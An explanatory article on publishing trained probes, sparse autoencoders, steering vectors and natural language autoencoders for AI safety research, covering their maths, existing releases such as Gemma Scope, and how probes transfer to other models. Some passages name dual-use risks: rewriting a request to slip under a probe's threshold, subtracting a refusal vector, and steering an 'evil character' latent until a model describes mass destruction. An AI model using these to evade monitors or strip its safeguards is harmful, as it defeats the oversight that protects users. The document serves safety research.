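# Sharing Trained Probes, Sparse Autoencoders and Steering Vectors for AI Safety Research

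## Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors as files that can be shared

Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors are small add-ons to a language model. They read or change the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, without altering the model itself. AI safety researchers use them to detect deception or harmful requests, to look for the concepts a model works with, and to steer its behaviour. Each is a collection of numbers, so a researcher who has trained one can publish it as a file, called an artifact, which other people can load without repeating the training.

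### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, called the residual stream, as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing itself.

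An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token. Its length is the model's width, which is 3,584 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B, three of the open models that *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 1,000-token prompt produces 32,000 activations.

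All three artifacts rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the working assumption that models encode many concepts as directions in the space of activations. The further an activation lies along the direction for deception, for example, the more strongly that concept is present. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hypothesis doesn't need to hold for every concept and layer to be useful in practice, as long as the structure is approximately linear in enough places.

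A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine which activations a text produces. A checkpoint is a saved version of those weights. Developers usually train a base model on general text, then train it further to make successors, such as a chat version. Each successor is a new checkpoint, and the same sentence produces somewhat different activations in it than in the base model.

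### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from an activation x. The simplest kind computes a score

score = w·x + b

where w is a list of weights as long as the activation, w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and b is a fixed offset. Only the position of x along the direction w counts. An activation can move any distance at right angles to w without changing its score.

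To train a probe, a researcher collects labelled examples (a few hundred are often enough), runs the model on them and records the activations at one layer. Two methods of finding w are common. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, with a score of zero giving one half, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities best fit the labels. The difference of class means requires no fitting. It is the average activation of the examples that show the behaviour minus the average activation of those that do not.

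A prompt has many tokens but a probe must return one score, so the probe's maker also chooses a pooling rule. The probe may use only the last token, average over several (Tsatsos averages the last eight), or learn how much weight to give each token.

A steering vector is also a direction, but one that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. The later layers process h′ as if the model had computed it. The vector v is often a difference of means again, though in one early method it was just the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Ostermann and colleagues also describe methods that find v by optimisation. Steering doesn't change the weights, so setting α to zero restores the original model.

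A toy example shows how closely the two are related. Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers. Two recorded activations come from honest answers, (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), and two come from deceptive ones, (2, 3, 1) and (4, 1, 1). The honest mean is (1, 1, 1), the deceptive mean is (3, 2, 1), and the difference is (2, 1, 0). Using that difference as w and setting b = −5.5 puts a score of zero halfway between the two means. The honest examples score −4.5 and −0.5, and the deceptive ones score 1.5 and 3.5. A new activation, (1, 2, 5), scores 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×5 − 5.5 = −1.5, which is on the honest side. The 5 doesn't affect the score because the third number in w is zero.

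The same three numbers can also serve as v. With α = 1, the new activation becomes (3, 3, 5) and its score rises to 3.5, well onto the deceptive side. With α = −1, the deceptive example (4, 1, 1) becomes (2, 0, 1) and its score falls from 3.5 to −1.5. Setting α = 1 moves the honest mean exactly onto the deceptive mean. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) calibrates its steering vectors this way.

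Only the model's output can show whether it then lies more. Bajwa and Poesio tested directions for three behaviours in one 8-billion-parameter model. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave the best detector on new data, while the difference of means steered best. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), the pattern reversed, possibly because of how the training replies were written. Sycophancy was also easiest to detect at layer 19 but easiest to steer at layers 6 to 10. On new data for deception and high-stakes situations, steering shifted the model's yes-or-no verdict on a transcript but barely changed the replies it wrote. A direction that detects well may therefore steer badly, so a publisher has to test it for each use.

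### Thresholds and AUROC

To turn a probe's scores into decisions, someone has to pick a threshold, the value above which the probe flags a transcript. Suppose a probe scores nine transcripts. The four deceptive ones get 4, 3, 1 and −1, and the five honest ones get 2, −0.5, −2, −3 and −4. With the threshold at zero, the probe flags three of the deceptive transcripts and one of the honest ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 2.5 brings that rate to zero, but the probe then flags only two of the deceptive transcripts. Lowering it to −1.5 catches all four deceptive transcripts but also flags two honest ones.

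AUROC (also written AUC) measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The nine transcripts form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one deceptive and one honest transcript. The deceptive one scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85.

One measure can fall much more than the other on new data. If every score in the example dropped by 3.5 on a new dataset, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold of zero would catch only one of the four deceptive transcripts. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests lost some AUROC on a second collection of prompts, but a threshold that had caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first collection caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in the second.

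False positives matter a lot when the target is rare. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms. Kramár, Engels and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). When they set the probes' thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

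### Sparse autoencoders

For a probe or a difference-of-means vector, someone has to decide in advance which behaviour to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions from a mass of activations and then rewrites each activation as a combination of a few dictionary entries. It works in two steps:

f = σ(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + d

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E and the offsets c turn the activation x into a much longer list of numbers, and the function σ sets most of them to zero, which gives the sparse code f. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma models, σ keeps a number only if it exceeds a cutoff learned for that position. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each number in the code by its own column of the matrix D, then adds up the results and an offset d to get x̂, an approximation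 of the original activation. Each entry of the dictionary is called a latent, and its column in D is its direction.

Training minimises the sum of two terms. The first is reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and x̂. The second is the number of latents in use, which researchers call L0, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the penalty for each latent. Suppose the activation is (3.1, 2.9, 0) and the dictionary contains (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), among others. The first two entries together rebuild the activation perfectly but use two latents. The third entry alone, multiplied by three, gives (3, 3, 0), with an error of 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the total is 0.2 with two latents and 0.12 with one, so training favours the single latent. Researchers hope that an entry that reduces the number of latents needed across very many texts matches something a person can describe.

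In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) showed a language model texts on which a latent was active and texts on which it was not, and asked it to explain what the latent matches. They then tested whether the explanation was good enough to pick out the active texts from a new list. Once a latent has a trustworthy description, its value in the sparse code can serve as a detector score, like a probe's output, and its column in D can serve as a steering vector.

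Judging an SAE as a whole is harder. Researchers report how much of the variation in the activations the SAE fails to reconstruct, and how much worse the language model predicts text when x̂ replaces x. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on a reliable measure of quality.

### What the file holds and what it depends on

| Artifact | Numbers in the file | What a user must also know |
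|---|---|---|
| Probe | w and b, often with the averages and spreads that put inputs on a common scale | model and checkpoint, layer, pooling rule, threshold |
| Steering vector | v, sometimes one per layer | model and checkpoint, layers, token positions, the scale of α |
| SAE | E, D, the offsets and the cutoffs | model and checkpoint, layer, place within the layer, scaling of inputs |

The numbers can't be interpreted without the last column. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves identically. In the toy model, if the first and third numbers of every activation are swapped and the weights are adjusted to match, the model produces the same text as before. But the deceptive examples are now (1, 3, 2) and (1, 1, 4), and the old probe misses both, giving them −0.5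 and −2.5. The coordinates in real models are not quite so arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that individual coordinates take on some special significance during training, and tentatively attributed this to the standard training algorithm. Even so, a user cannot tell from 4,096 numbers alone which model they fit.

Smaller mismatches are easier to make. Tsatsos numbers layers from zero and skips the first entry in the list of activations that the usual software returns, so his layer 17 is entry 18. He also feeds prompts in without the special start token or the formatting that chat models expect. Anyone who reads the neighbouring layer or leaves the start token in still gets a score and no error message, because the vector has the right length. Careful publishers also make mistakes. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the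 download page for the SAEs of a 4-billion-parameter chat model, sorts them into folders by their place in the model and supplies a settings file with each, but its worked example attributes one folder to a different model with 270 million parameters.

### Size and cost

A probe for a model of width 3,584 consists of 3,585 numbers, about 14 kilobytes at four bytes each. Bajwa and Poesio store five probes and the steering vectors for a five-layer block in roughly half a megabyte per behaviour. Training takes little compute. Tsatsos used 450 prompts, and the model has to process each one only once. Running a probe adds almost no compute, since the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that theirs uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a second language model process every request.

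At the same width, an SAE with 16,384 latents needs about 117 million numbers for its two matrices, and one with about a million latents needs 7.5 billion. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained each SAE in *Gemma Scope* on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, one training step for an SAE with 131,000 latents processed 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that rate, training on 8 billion tokens would take about a day, not counting the work of producing and storing the activations. The suite has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity. Building it took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, needed about 110 petabytes, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

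### When sharing is worthwhile

These costs affect the case for sharing, which also depends on whether the artifact still works outside the setting it was made for, whether anyone can check it, and who could be harmed.

An artifact that works only on the checkpoint and dataset it came from saves its users little work, because models change every few months and no two projects monitor the same traffic. How well an artifact must transfer to be useful differs among the three kinds. A user whose probe fails can easily train another if the labelled examples are available, so the examples may be more useful than the probe's weights. Few groups outside the large companies could rebuild a suite of SAEs, so even SAEs that fit a new model imperfectly may be better than none.

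A user cannot tell whether a file is labelled correctly by looking at its numbers. In the toy example, (2, 1, 0) pushes towards deception and (−2, −1, 0) pushes away from it, but either could carry the other's label without looking wrong. A manifest (a machine-readable record of the artifact's origin) and a checksum (a fingerprint of the file's bytes) can confirm that a user has the file the author published, but not that the author described it correctly. Checking the description requires running the artifact on the right model with suitable test data.

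Steering vectors can cause harm because α can take either sign. A vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often may well make it refuse them less often when subtracted, and anyone who can run the model's weights can subtract it. Publishing a probe is also risky, because an attacker with both the probe and the model could rewrite a request until its score fell below the threshold. For SAEs, even listing what is being released is difficult. The 2024 Gemma Scope suite, for example, contains more than 30 million latents, too many for people to inspect one by one.

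## What has been released so far

Most published artifacts are SAEs. Google DeepMind and Alibaba have each released hundreds for their own open models, and other researchers have added more. Shared tools make many of these SAEs easy to load and browse. Probes and steering vectors tend to be released with individual papers. In May 2026, Anthropic released a new kind of artifact that describes activations in plain English.

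### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

The first Gemma Scope, from 2024, mostly covers the 2- and 9-billion-parameter base versions of Gemma 2. Lieberum and colleagues released it because the cost of training a full suite was limiting research outside industry. It includes SAEs for only one chat model, and for only three of that model's layers.

Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers all ten Gemma 3 models: a base version ("pt" in the file names) and a chat version ("it") at each of five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues keep a separate download folder for each model and license the suite under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone reuse it with credit.

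A transformer layer consists of attention, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which then processes each token separately. The suite has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP in every layer of every model. Each of these three sites has SAEs with two dictionary widths at two levels of sparsity, for a total of 12 per layer. Four layers in each model, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a wider choice of SAEs.

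The suite also contains transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, so their latents represent steps in the computation. Researchers use them to trace how one latent influences another. Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders extend these designs to several layers at once, to capture concepts spread across layers.

| Type | Layers | Widths | Target L0 (active latents per token) |
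|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, at each of three sites | all | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| SAE, at each of three sites | four | 16k, 64k, 256k, and 1m for the residual stream only | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoder | all | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| Transcoder | four | 16k, 64k, 256k | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoder | four, taken together | 64k, 256k, 512k, 1m | 50, 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 270M and 1B models only | all, taken together | 256k, 512k | 50, 150 |

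The developers' post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most users use the residual-stream SAEs from the four chosen layers, with a width of 262k (listed as 256k in the table) and 30 to 60 active latents. It recommends the transcoders, which cover every layer, for tracing computations.

Every base-model SAE has a chat counterpart. McDougall and colleagues made the chat SAEs by training the base SAEs further on conversations, with user prompts from two public collections and replies from the Gemma models. This was quicker than training from scratch, and it lets users compare a chat SAE directly with the base SAE it came from.

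The suite has more than a trillion parameters in total, up from hundreds of billions in its predecessor. Google DeepMind believes the suite is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

### Qwen, Llama and the "misaligned persona" SAEs

Alibaba's Qwen models now have a comparable suite. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released 544 SAEs, two for each layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The SAEs cover only the residual stream. Each has between 32,000 and 128,000 latents and keeps only the 50 or 100 most active on each token. Six of the seven models are base models, so the suite directly matches only one chat model, Qwen3.5-27B.

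According to Alibaba Cloud, the Qwen Team trained the SAEs on half a billion tokens, at most an eighth of the number used for each SAE in the first Gemma Scope. The models and SAE designs differ, so the smaller number doesn't prove that the Qwen Team's SAEs are worse, but a user who needs features for rare concepts should first check that these SAEs have them.

In 2024, He and colleagues released the Llama Scope suite for Llama-3.1-8B. Individuals have also published transcoders for Qwen3 and for small Llama and Gemma models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan ahead, used transcoders with 163,840 latents that Hanna and colleagues had made for Qwen3. Some suites were built for purposes other than safety research. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* contains 64 SAEs trained on programming text to help build a draft model, a small model that speeds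 up a larger one by proposing its next tokens.

Safety researchers can use SAEs to study why fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, can make it misbehave much more generally. OpenAI researchers traced this effect in GPT-4o to a few latents for "misaligned personas", but outsiders don't have access to GPT-4o's weights. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), a small release from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, partly replicated the result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and included SAEs for both.

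The researchers subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's. They took the 200 latents, out of 131,072 at a layer, whose directions best matched the difference. They then read the texts that activated these latents and steered with each one to see whether the model chose more harmful answers to 32 two-option questions. In Llama, they found a latent that was active on prompts asking a chatbot to play an evil character, without having to know in advance that it existed. Turning it up made the model describe plans for mass destruction. Switching off ten such latents in a single layer made misaligned replies much less common but didn't eliminate them.

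Licence terms differ between releases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which tested several published sets, lists CC-BY-4.0 for Gemma Scope 2, Apache 2.0 for the Llama-3.1-8B transcoders and MIT for the Qwen3 transcoders. All three licences allow reuse, including commercial reuse. The paper used one set of cross-layer transcoders with its maker's personal permission. The underlying model also has its own licence, so people who want to run the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on Gemma still have to accept Google's terms for the model.

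### Natural language autoencoders

Someone has to work out what each SAE latent means. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) skip that step by turning an activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) released the training code and trained NLAs for several open models, alongside their paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

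An NLA is a pair of language models, both made from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The reward doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text that reconstructed well. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, and during the main training they penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far.

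Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the auditors to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

The descriptions also contain false statements. For example, an NLA might wrongly describe a text about a historical dynasty as mentioning a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the text's theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. NLAs are therefore good for suggesting hypotheses, which need checking by another method.

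NLAs can also produce steering vectors. In one experiment, Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered with the difference between the results. The rhyme changed about half the time.

The released pairs are far larger than any probe and most SAEs. The verbalizer for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, available for download at *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, is a complete 7-billion-parameter model. The reconstructor is a separate download, and both are under the Apache 2.0 license. Together they recover about 75% of the variation in the activations they were trained on.

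The main stage of training the NLA for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, so sharing it saves users considerable money. Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. This makes it impractical to use on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes and SAEs still take less compute for continuous monitoring.

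### How a user finds and loads an artifact

Most of these files are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload models and data. Each upload has its own page, and the quality of the documentation varies by author. Many uploads are in personal accounts, including the NLA pair for Qwen.

SAELens, a free software library, keeps a list of known SAEs and loads them by name. The user gives two names. The first identifies the release, such as "gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post", and the second identifies the SAE within it by layer, width and sparsity. SAELens then downloads the file and returns the SAE with its settings.

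The sample code on Google's page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model tries to load layer 12 from a folder that, according to the technical paper, contains only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29.

Users have to find for themselves whatever SAELens does not cover. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) could load SAEs for three models with one short name each. But SAELens could not yet load the Gemma Scope transcoders, so the paper used a file chosen by hand for each layer. The target was about 100 active latents, and the files chosen for the first 11 layers averaged between 70 and 115. Anyone who wants to repeat the work needs the paper's list of file names.

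They also wrote that they knew of no public transcoders for Llama-3.1-8B. A year later, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used a set for that model and credited it to the 2024 Llama Scope release. Either the transcoders became public in the meantime, or people looking for them missed them.

Neuronpedia is a website for browsing artifacts without installing anything. Each latent's page shows the texts that activate the latent most and a machine-written description. On a model's page, such as *qwen3.5-2b*, users can search the descriptions or enter a sentence to see which latents activate. Users can also steer some models in the browser. The site has hosted the "misaligned persona" SAEs since September 2025, so anyone can increase the "evil character" latent's activation without owning a graphics card.

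Neuronpedia has only part of what is on Hugging Face. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), which announced additions to the site in May, lists three SAEs from Qwen-Scope, each from a middle layer of a different model. It also lists four by Adam Karvonen for Qwen3 models and one for Olmo 3, another open model. The site runs two NLAs, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and allows each user 120 requests an hour by default. It also offers its descriptions and example texts as bulk downloads, which many researchers may find more useful than the SAE weights.

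### Probes and steering vectors

These arrangements were built around SAEs. Neuronpedia invites researchers to contribute SAEs, NLAs and transcoders for tracing circuits, but its call for contributions in May didn't mention probes or steering vectors. The site does have a section for one well-known direction, the Assistant Axis, which tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant character.

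Someone looking for other directions usually has to start from a paper and follow its links. A typical example is the J++ lens, a set of matrices, one per layer, for reading out the concepts a model is working with. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) put the code on GitHub and a demonstration on Neuronpedia, while the matrices are in a personal Hugging Face account.

Some groups instead publish code or data for making a direction. The 2025 paper on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, came with code that computes a vector from a description of the trait. The FIBS dataset provides data for training probes. With either, users can build a vector or probe for their own model.

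AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, came with the closest thing to a bulk release of steering vectors. They published dictionaries for Gemma 2 models that are as large as an SAE's, but they learned each direction from examples of a named concept, so every direction has a label.

Another obstacle to sharing probes is that some of the most thoroughly tested ones, such as those Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, read the activations of closed models. Outsiders can't record those activations, so publishing the probes' weights would mainly help people at the company that owns the model, or an attacker who had stolen it.

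### Do shared dictionaries still matter?

Enthusiasm for SAEs has fallen since the first Gemma Scope, partly because of AxBench, which compared methods for steering a model towards a concept and for detecting the concept in text. Prompting was best at steering, simple methods such as the difference of means were best at detection, and SAEs were not competitive at either.

On 1 December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and would instead pick concrete safety problems and measure progress on them. Less than three weeks later, the same team released Gemma Scope 2, saying that it had made fundamental SAE research a lower priority but hoped others would find the suite useful. McDougall and colleagues' list of open problems still includes finding tasks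 on which SAEs can be measured against simple baselines.

The AI company Goodfire has made a more radical criticism. Each MLP contains thousands of units called neurons, each of which produces one number per token. Early researchers tried to interpret individual neurons and often failed, because one neuron would respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that the model has more concepts than neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts together. If that is right, researchers need something like an SAE to separate the concepts.

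In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the evidence. He retrained that image model with more modern design choices but the same size and data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none originally. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's strong positive and strong negative values separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations to include.

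A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measured some of this in another Qwen model. Setting the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is easier than what a safety monitor has to do, such as distinguishing a request for help making a poison from a question about treating poisoning. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

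Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results suggest that neurons could replace shared SAEs and steering vectors more readily than shared probes.

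Even if Goodfire is right, descriptions of the neurons would still be worth sharing. Everyone who has the model already has its neurons, so nobody would need to train, store or verify a dictionary. But someone still has to find out what each neuron does, and Goodfire has published an atlas of its results. These descriptions are also specific to one model, and a user would need to know whether they still hold after further training.

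Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed direction, moving from a long-term effort to break models down into understandable parts to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that the newest models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Lindsey concludes that methods that inspect activations directly have become more urgent. The change is a setback for building a complete dictionary, but it could increase demand for good probes.

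SAEs still have some defenders. The Qwen Team accepts that researchers have mostly used them to describe models after the fact, and tries to show that developers can use them too. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by activation, found one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, which kept the reply in English. It also used latents to classify toxic text in several languages and to reduce unwanted language switching during training. Examples like the Chinese latent show that the method can work, but they don't show how often it beats a simpler one. Anthropic's fellows were also still designing new SAEs in June. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described a version that works on whole conversational turns.

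Most of this criticism is about whether to train more SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 is already trained, so it is worth using even if it only occasionally leads to a useful hypothesis. To justify training another suite, a developer would have to show that it reveals things that neurons, probes and NLAs miss.

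## Theory: when a fixed direction survives a change of model

A published artifact is a fixed set of numbers, but people want to use it on models that keep changing. Whether it still works on a new model depends largely on whether that model was trained from the original model's weights or from scratch.

### Successors inherit their coordinates

Further training starts from the base model's weights and changes them in many small steps. The two models are identical before the first step, so a direction that represents deception in one also represents it in the other. Later steps can move the direction, but rotating the whole residual stream would not lower the training loss, because the rotated model would make exactly the same predictions.

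Experiments give this some support. In two 2024 studies that Tsatsos cites, Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on simple synthetic tasks added a small change on top of existing abilities, and Prakash and colleagues found that the same components kept track of which object has which property before and after fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) took 171 emotion vectors from the tuned model at each of three sizes and applied them unchanged to both that model and its base version. The two models' average readings on neutral dialogues had correlations of 0.997 to 0.999 across the emotions. That doesn't prove that the vectors rank individual dialogues in the same order in both models.

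A small change in the activations also does not guarantee that an artifact still works. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports a cosine similarity above 0.96 between activations before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. The similarity between the SAE latents computed from those activations fell as low as 0.557.

### Separately trained models share no coordinates

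The rotation argument from the toy model holds for real transformers. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves it for any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The proof multiplies the initial token vectors by Q, undoes Q in every matrix that reads from the residual stream, and applies Q in every matrix that writes to it. Most current models also rescale each activation by its length before a layer reads it, but rotation doesn't change lengths. An older kind of rescaling, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which does depend on the axes. *SliceGPT* handles this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. The paper applies the theorem by rotating models so that the least important information is in the last few coordinates, then deleting those coordinates.

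There is therefore no reason to expect two models that start from different random weights to end up with the same coordinates, even if they learn the same concepts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) consider two models of the same width that give every possible next token the same score on every input. If neither model has redundant dimensions at its final layer, a single invertible matrix converts one model's final activations into the other's. A constant shift may also be needed if the output step includes offsets. The matrix can stretch and shear the activations as well as rotate them.

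Every linear probe on one model then has an exact counterpart on the other that gives every text the same score. But the counterpart contains different numbers, and to calculate them researchers must first estimate the matrix by running both models on the same texts. The guarantee also covers probes built from polynomials up to a fixed degree, but not probes that rely on a few chosen products of coordinates. When Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates but kept such a probe's original choice of products, its predictions became far worse than guessing the same value every time.

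### What the linear representation hypothesis leaves open

All this assumes that there is a direction to preserve. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent every feature as a direction, while the weak form holds that they represent some features this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the strong form. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers used in addition along a spiral. The weak form is hard to refute, because finding a feature that isn't represented as a direction doesn't contradict it.

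One proposed definition makes linear representation a claim that experiments can refute. A feature is linearly represented at a given layer of a given model, over a given collection of texts, if some linear readout predicts it with an average error below a stated limit. A successful probe is evidence for one such claim, and a new model or collection of texts requires a new claim. Probe accuracy also depends on how the feature is labelled. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes told black discs from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%.

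The survey also distinguishes between whether a feature can be read and whether the model uses it. Only an intervention such as steering can test the second. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) connects reading and steering mathematically through a special way of measuring angles between activations. Its theory covers only the final layer, but most probes and steering vectors work best in the middle of a model.

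A steering vector may work on some texts but not others. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) points out that success on texts like those used to make the vector is evidence only of local linearity, just as a small stretch of a curve looks straight. For the vector to work on unfamiliar texts, the same direction must have the same effect over a much wider region.

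### What rotation costs a probe

Suppose the direction exists and further training rotates it by an angle θ. How much worse does the old probe get?

Let the probe's scores for honest and deceptive texts follow two bell curves with the same spread σ, and let d′ be the distance between their averages, measured in spreads. Pick one text of each kind at random and subtract the honest score from the deceptive one. The difference also follows a bell curve, with average d′σ. Its spread is σ√2, because the two variances add. AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

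AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.90 requires d′/√2 = 1.28, so d′ is about 1.81.

Now suppose that the activations of each class form a round cloud, equally spread in every direction, and that the probe's weights w point from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. In the successor, the line between the centres has turned by θ but kept its length. The clouds are as wide along w as before, but the distance between their centres along w has shrunk by a factor of cos θ:

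new d′ = d′ cos θ

A 30° rotation (cos θ = 0.866) reduces the separation from 1.81 to 1.57 and the AUROC from 0.90 to Φ(1.11), or about 0.87.

| Rotation | Share of separation kept | AUROC, if 0.90 before |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 97% | 0.89 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.87 |
| 45° | 71% | 0.82 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.74 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 |

The same formula explains why probes fail on unrelated models. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 1/√4096, or 1/64. If the second model's deception direction is effectively random relative to the first model's, the probe keeps less than 2% of the separation, and its AUROC will be about 0.51 or 0.49.

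### Movement that a probe cannot detect

Directions at right angles to w don't affect a probe's score, and Lee and Kondor call them the probe-invisible subspace. In a model of width 4,096, this subspace has 4,095 dimensions for a single probe.

In the toy model, w and the difference between the honest and deceptive means are both (2, 1, 0). Suppose further training changes the difference to (2, 1, 2). The difference has turned by 42°, but the average scores of the two classes are still 5 apart because the third number in w is zero. If the spread along w hasn't changed either, the AUROC stays the same.

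This is consistent with the cosine formula because the difference has also grown longer, from √5 to 3. For round clouds, a new probe could use all of that length, so the old one captures √5/3, or about 75%, of the separation now available, which matches the cosine of 42°. The formula therefore gives the loss relative to the best new probe. It gives the drop from the old AUROC only if the total separation stays the same. A user needs to compare the old probe with its old AUROC when deciding whether it is still good enough, and with the new probe when deciding whether to retrain.

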